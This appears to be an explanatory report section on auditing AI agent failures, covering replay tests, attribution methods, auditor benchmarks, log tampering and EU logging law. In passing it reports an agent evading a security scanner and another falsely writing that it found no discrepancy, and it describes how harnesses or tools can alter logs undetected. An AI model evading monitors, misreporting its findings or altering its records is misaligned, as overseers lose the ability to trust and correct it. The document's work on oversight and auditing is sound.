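Suppose the auditor restores the run to the moment before the assistant wrote the email, connects it to a fake mail server, and replays each version 100 times. These invented results show how many replays end in a leak:

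| | Rule missing, as it happened | Rule restored |
|---|---|---|
| **Note present, as it happened** | 90 | 10 |
| **Note removed** | 30 | 0 |

Both candidates turn out to be causes. One replay of each version would not have been enough, because a model's choices can vary between runs. Even after ten replays without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 28%, using a 95% interval. Without the grant, the harness would prompt the manager every time, and replaying the assistant can't show how the manager would have answered.

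A replay can also differ unintentionally from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, using a fixed program and simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies of each state always agreed, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference. The final scores were always identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An auditor should therefore first replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original.

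An auditor may be unable to reproduce a commercial model's output exactly. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that a hosted model's output can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, although a local model with a fixed seed can produce identical output each time. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

The replay's starting point also matters, because removing the note on day 20 measures only its effect on later decisions. If the note had already led the assistant to add the agency to a mailing list, the replay would have to start on day 9 to capture that effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE, in which agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correctly repaired code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. Correcting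 only the agent's history would have left any faulty code from its earlier fixes in place.

### Several right answers to "which step was at fault?"

In the invented results, restoring the rule prevents 80 leaks and removing the note prevents 60. The sum is 140, although there were only 90 leaks, because many leaks needed both conditions and are counted twice.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the total without double counting. They average the effect of adding each fault over every order in which the faults could be added:

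lost rule = ½ × (30 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 10) = 55

note = ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 35

The shares now add up to 90. Shah tested the method on a synthetic process in which harm occurred only if two steps went wrong together. The method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a true total of 0.91, and almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. He has validated it only on synthetic cases like this one, where he knew the answer beforehand.

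If the auditor has to name one step as the cause of a failure, the choice depends on how that step is defined. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the task of attributing failures to steps and the Who&When benchmark, picks the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. For the office assistant, that is arguably the compaction on day 6. Shah's rule picks the latest step at which deciding again still has a measurable chance of rescuing the run, which is probably the choice of recipients and attachments on day 20. He prefers the latest step because repeating an early one also repeats every later decision, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter.

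A company deciding what to repair might give a third answer, such as the grant, because narrowing it would take little work and would also stop other leaks. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assumes that a single early decision introduces the error behind a failure. That assumption may hold for many failed tasks, but it fits poorly when several acceptable steps had to combine to cause the failure.

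### How well models find the step

Language models can read far more records than people can, so companies will want them to do the auditing. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as auditors on 596 runs, which averaged 24 steps and involved no attacker. The main results cover 536 synthetic runs, 400 of them risky. Each score below combines misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

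| Task | Trained people | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run was risky | 91.0 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 89.6 | 59.4 | 56.2 |
| Find them and choose among 5 types of failure | 81.6 | 45.9 | 44.4 |
| Find them and choose among 12 subtypes | 73.2 | 36.1 | 33.6 |

The five types concern what the user authorised, what the system can do, the facts, the required procedure and the state of the task. Sonnet had the best detection score of the 13 general models. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

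Some of these scores overstate how well the models did. A guess counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the risky step, so a random guess in a 24-step run would locate a given risky step about 27% of the time. Models also benefited from seeing how the run ended. When Wang and colleagues cut the risky runs off just after the first risky action and mixed them with partial safe runs, the best detection score fell to 64.4.

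A real cumulative failure may be even harder to audit than the risky runs in Wang and colleagues' test. They made those runs by inserting one to three errors into safe ones, so each had something wrong at a particular step. They also kept only runs that all three reviewers accepted, which removed the unclear cases and probably raised the human scores.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can explain what went wrong in a run, though it has no labels for individual steps. It includes delayed triggers, which are risks that enter a run early and take effect several turns later. Each unsafe run has labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on detecting unsafe runs, while a checker that flagged every run would score 66.4%. The model identified the source in 33.6% of unsafe runs, the harm in 30.2% and the type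 of failure in only 13.5%. Guessing among the 14 failure types would be right about 7% of the time.

A small guard model called AgentDoG, from an overlapping research team, did better on all three diagnoses, scoring 46.8% on the source. The labels may be part of the difficulty. A final human review changed at least one detailed label in 129 of the 497 unsafe runs, and each run could have only one main label of each kind.

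Shah reports that the best model judges named the right step only about 14% of the time on the original Who&When benchmark. Reading the whole log at once may be one reason, since models on that benchmark located the step better when they read the log in stages. A newer version, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 cases in which researchers replayed a run and inserted one error, so they knew where it was. *CausalFlow* (2026) also changes individual steps, then looks for the smallest repair that turns a failed run into a successful one. These methods are more reliable than a model's reading of a log, but they still have to be adapted to failures with several causes.

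All these scores come from models older than the strongest ones now available, so current models may well do better.

### Choosing which steps to check

Nobody can examine every step of a long run closely. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the coding benchmark of the same name) studied which steps matter most. It separated actions that change the environment, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that don't, such as looking one up. Each additional deviation in an environment-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on simulated airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in other actions had little or no effect.

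A 92% cut in the odds of success would take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from odds of four to one down to 0.32 to one, or a 24% chance. When Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues added a safeguard that included a check before each environment-changing action, one Qwen model's success rate on the airline tasks rose by 28% in relative terms.

These results measure task success, not harm. The airline and retail tasks come from τ-bench, which grades the final state of a simulated database, so a lookup can hurt the score only by influencing a later change. In the office assistant's run, reading the customer records made the leak possible, even though it changed nothing outside the agent's own system. The compaction, the note and the grant changed nothing outside it either. An auditor should therefore start with actions that affect the outside world, then examine any step that changes what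 the agent will later know or be allowed to do.

Sampling steps at random would work badly. An auditor who read 5% of the steps in a long run would have a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five steps in the example, and about a one in three million chance of seeing all five. Sampling serious actions, such as emails to outsiders, and tracing each one back through its whole history makes more sense. The sample should also include a few complete runs chosen at random, because some failures, such as the trading agents' failure to sell their old shares, leave no serious action to trace.

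### When the log itself is wrong

An audit can't be more reliable than its records, and the harness being audited usually writes them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* adds that most agents use simple log files, which a malicious tool or skill can overwrite.

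Records can also be incomplete without tampering. The coding harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

A common protection for logs is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. It can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply in 14 runs and attribute an invented sentence to the model in another 14, and the hash chain verified every time.

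Careful reading was not much better. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of genuine ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of genuine ones.

The successful method used a second log, written outside the harness, that recorded the messages to and from the model and the programs that ran. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the method fails if the harness can also alter the second log. Still, many companies already keep a similar second record of the most important actions. For example, the office assistant's employer can compare the assistant's log with the mail server's.

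Zhao shows why such a comparison is necessary. One confirmed email with customer records disproves the claim that no data left the company. Proving the claim requires evidence that no emails are missing from the assistant's log, and the log itself can't provide that, however well the company protects it. When a necessary record has been lost, Zhao says the auditor should call the question undecidable and name the missing record.

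### The agent's own explanation

An agent's log often contains its reasoning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to keep that reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent. These records can help auditors see what an agent was trying to do. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model evaded the security scanner, it wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was acting for that purpose.

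An innocent explanation from the agent is weaker evidence, because it may be false. In the test by Jia and colleagues, an agent handling building permits wrote that it had found no discrepancy just after finding one. Even an outside log of the model's messages shows only what the model wrote, not whether it was true.

Models that read these logs tend to trust the agent's words too much. The three models that Dai and colleagues used as auditors named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, with the failing test and the final code changes also available to them. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. When asked simply what had happened in the 14 runs with an invented sentence, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated that sentence as the agent's report every time.

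The agent's reasoning is most useful to an auditor as a lead. If the assistant wrote on day 20 that the agency "usually gets the results", the auditor knows to look for the note and test its effect in a replay.

### Keeping the evidence without creating another leak

A complete log of the assistant's context would include a second copy of the customer records, in a place where more people might read it. Logging a fingerprint of each attachment instead reduces this exposure, because an auditor can still confirm that the email contained a particular file. But nobody can replay a run from fingerprints, so the company has to keep the full context somewhere if it wants to test what caused a failure.

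*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests encrypting sensitive fields and limiting access by purpose. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing different people different views of the same record. A developer might see the run in detail, while a customer whose data leaked would see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

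### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on how people use the system or what product contains it. An ordinary AI sales assistant is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk systems must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the article, lists the purposes of these logs as identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system after its release and during use.

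Companies that supply such a system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The same minimum applies to organisations that use one, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period. Six months may be too short for an agent with persistent memory, because a stored note can outlast the log that shows where it came from.

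These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Detailed technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

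Zhao mainly criticizes Article 12 for requiring logging without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A system could therefore comply and still lack the summaries, memory sources and approval details needed for the office assistant's audit.

Zhao describes two drafts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in the summer of 2026. AI 200-2 covers the evaluation of AI systems, and AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems, including their approval controls, to future work. A September draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, deals more directly with agents' logs and calls for tamper-evident records. But its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that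 the assistant sent an email on day 20, but not that it went to the agency.
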